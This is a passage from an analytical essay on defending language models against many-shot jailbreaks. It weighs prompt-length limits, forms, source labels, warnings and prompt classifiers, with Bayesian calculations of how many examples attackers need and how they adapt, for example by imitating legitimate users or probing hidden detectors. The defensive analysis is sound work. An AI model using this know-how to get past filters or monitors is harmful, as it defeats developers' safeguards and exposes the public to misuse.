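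A limit on length therefore works best together with a limit on the strength of each example. The ideal filter described earlier rejects any example that would by itself raise the posterior above 3 per cent, which leaves an attacker needing ten examples. If the prompt also had room for only nine, the posterior could not rise above about 46 per cent. Neither limit would stop the attack alone. (This calculation is original.)

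These limits would also stop a company from using examples to teach the model an unusual but harmless style, though the company could usually ask for the style in words instead. But a user who wants a summary of a long report has to give the model the text itself.

Limits on prompt length have little effect on a sophisticated model, whose posterior already levels off at 15 per cent when all the attackers imitate legitimate users. Attackers who hold back enough to stay credible may need only one short prompt, if legitimate users also send it.

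A developer could instead limit the variety of prompts, for instance by replacing free text with a form. Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, study a sender who has only k messages, such as a loan officer who must summarise an investigation as one of the bank's fixed grades. The limit matters only if k is smaller than both the number of states and the number of actions. If a need is either legitimate or not, and the model either complies or refuses, a form with two options leaves the sender's best payoff unchanged. With a 50 per cent threshold, up to 18 attackers could still succeed.

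A form can restrict attackers when the model offers several kinds of help. Suppose the 18 legitimate users are ten toxicologists, six crime novelists and two locksmiths. The model gives each kind of help only if the user is at least 50 per cent likely to have that particular need. A form with an option for each need and one for "none of these" allows up to 18 attackers to succeed alongside the 18 legitimate users. If the form has only one option besides "none of these", Aybas and Turkel's solution assigns it to the most common need, so ten toxicologists and at most ten attackers get help. The developer stops eight attackers and loses eight legitimate users. (This example is original.)

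Removing a few of the sender's possible messages has very little effect when many remain. Aybas and Turkel prove that one more message can add at most 2/(k−1) of what the sender already gets with k messages. Going from 100 messages to 101 therefore adds at most about 2 per cent, and even short prompts in ordinary language allow far more than 100 messages.

### Source labels and warnings

A developer can label each part of a prompt with its source, so that the model can distinguish the user's words from a web page or its own earlier replies. The developer can also sanitise the input by altering or removing suspect text, such as imitations of those labels, before the model reads it. Ackerman and Panickssery tested fine-tuning and several kinds of sanitisation, and found that each provided some additional protection.

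If the model made full use of the labels, it would treat examples in a document as evidence only about the document's author, not about its own persona. An attacker who controlled only that document would then need a different attack. Models differ in whether they use the labels this way, and Liu and colleagues found such a difference between Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in their tests.

Source labels can protect users from hostile documents, but they don't protect a developer when the attacker is the user. The toxicologist's examples and those of her 100 imitators all carry the same accurate label, so the label has a likelihood ratio of one and doesn't help the model distinguish her from them.

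A warning that someone may have selected the examples has a similar weakness if the developer puts it in every prompt, because it doesn't help the model distinguish one user from another. It might lead a naive model to discount the examples, but the discount may be small. The general warning in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* lowered a model's trust in reporters by only about 0.4 in log odds. If a warning moved the persona's log odds by the same amount, one extra example of weight 0.5 would offset it.

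For a model trained to reason about selection, a more useful warning would include the current share of attackers, as suggested earlier, and the kinds of prompt they favour.

### Classifiers as a second source of information

A classifier can screen prompts before they reach the model. Anthropic reported in 2024 that classifying and modifying prompts worked better against many-shot jailbreaking than fine-tuning did, and that one such technique cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 2 per cent in one case. Its summary doesn't give the number of honest prompts the technique altered.

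The attacker's best response depends on how such a technique works. If it weakened every attack equally, the fall from 61 to 2 per cent would be a shift of 4.3 in log odds, and nine more examples, each of weight 0.5, would reverse it. If it caught 97 per cent of the attacks that would have succeeded and left the rest unchanged, longer prompts of the same kind might not help, and the attacker would do better to study the 3 per cent that got through.

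A classifier that reads only the prompt must give identical prompts the same score. It can make up for a naive model's failure to discount selected examples, but it can't tell the toxicologist from an attacker who copies her perfectly. For that, it needs information from outside the prompt, such as the history of an account. (A commenter on the work by Berczi and colleagues suggested a similar safeguard for robots, whose constant video and audio would be strong evidence against a false identity.)

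Even a real second source of information may have no effect until it is accurate enough. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, study a committed sender whose lies the receiver detects with a known probability. When that probability is low, the sender lies more often and both sides end up with the same payoffs as before. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor falsely reports three in seven innocent defendants as guilty. If the judge could detect half of these false reports, he could make twice as many, and the same number would get through. He starts to lose convictions only when the judge detects more than four in seven, because by then he is already reporting every innocent defendant as guilty. (The application to the courtroom is original.)

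The next table applies the idea to the invented population. All 100 attackers are assumed to imitate the 18 legitimate users, and a detector with outside information blocks some attackers but no legitimate users. Both models comply at a posterior of 50 per cent or more, and the examples are strong enough to persuade the naive model.

| Attackers blocked | True share of legitimate users among the rest | Who gets help from a naive model | Who gets help from a sophisticated model |
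|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 18 legitimate, 100 attackers | Nobody |
| 50% | 26% | 18 legitimate, 50 attackers | Nobody |
| 82% | 50% | 18 legitimate, 18 attackers | 18 legitimate, 18 attackers |
| 90% | 64% | 18 legitimate, 10 attackers | 18 legitimate, 10 attackers |
| 99% | 95% | 18 legitimate, 1 attacker | 18 legitimate, 1 attacker |

With a naive model, every improvement in the detector reduces the number of successful attackers, but with a sophisticated model the detector makes no difference until it blocks 82 per cent of attackers. At that point the model helps all the legitimate users again, but 18 attackers also succeed where none did before. Further improvements reduce that number. *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, which also studies a sender facing an imperfect lie detector, finds that better detection doesn't always change the amount of lying in the same direction.

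Min and Ederer find that their main results still hold when the detector sometimes flags true statements. In the table's population, a detector that blocked a tenth of legitimate users would have to block about 84 per cent of attackers before the sophisticated model helped anyone.

Keeping the detector's rules secret gives only temporary protection. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026), the receiver has a second source of information that the sender never sees, as when an online shopper reads an independent review site. The sender sees only the receiver's actions, but by varying the strength of its own evidence and noting where those actions change, it can gradually learn how the hidden source affects decisions.

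This learning is slow. The proven bound on the sender's total loss grows roughly as the number of rounds to the power of three quarters, so halving the bound on average loss takes about 16 times as many rounds. The result also requires the hidden source to follow the same rule throughout. A developer can make what attackers have learned out of date by often updating a small classifier, which is easier than retraining the whole model.

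### Does a filter only move the attacker?

Attackers can respond to a filter by switching to prompts that look more legitimate, but the filter may still give some protection. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a filter reduced attackers' success rate against Qwen3-VL-8B from 57.7 to 25.6 per cent. When attackers also altered their inputs to lower the classifier's risk score, the rate rose to 46.8 per cent, which reversed about two thirds of the protection. Against a classifier made more robust to such changes, it was 40.8 per cent. These attackers added small disturbances to their inputs and did not imitate honest users, so the experiment does not show that attackers end up sending legitimate-looking prompts.

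Switching to such prompts also makes an attack less effective against a naive model. In the earlier illustration, the rare prompt gave a naive model a posterior of 95 per cent, while the common one gave it 80 per cent. An attacker who has to include some ordinary conduct therefore needs more examples. When only three quarters of the examples matched the target persona, as in the earlier case, the attack needed 243 of them, which would not fit in a prompt with room for 200. A filter can therefore defeat some attackers by making them use weaker evidence, but only if something else limits how much they can send.

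The argument is strongest when attackers can copy a legitimate prompt exactly, because a filter that reads only the prompt must then block both attackers and legitimate users or neither. But some unwanted behaviour has no legitimate use, so a filter can block prompts that ask for it without turning away legitimate users.

Filters also make mistakes about ordinary prompts. At its default setting, Zhang and colleagues' classifier missed 3.3 per cent of harmful inputs and flagged 2.4 per cent of harmless ones. Applied to 1,000 users of whom 100 are attackers, it would flag about 97 attackers and 22 honest users. With only ten attackers, it would flag about ten attackers and 24 honest users, so most of the people it flagged would be honest. (This calculation is original.)

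These mistakes do more harm when they lead to a refusal than when they lead to added benign examples, which usually make the answer only slightly worse. Screening also slowed replies by 9 to 18 per cent across the five models that Zhang and colleagues timed.

The tests of harmless use covered tasks such as mathematics and reading diagrams, for which nobody needs behaviour that post-training discourages. The toxicologist, who does need such behaviour, would fare worse, because eight defending examples would double the number she needs from 8 to 16, just as they would for an attacker. Having her credentials checked would take her some time once, but it would provide evidence that most attackers could not copy.
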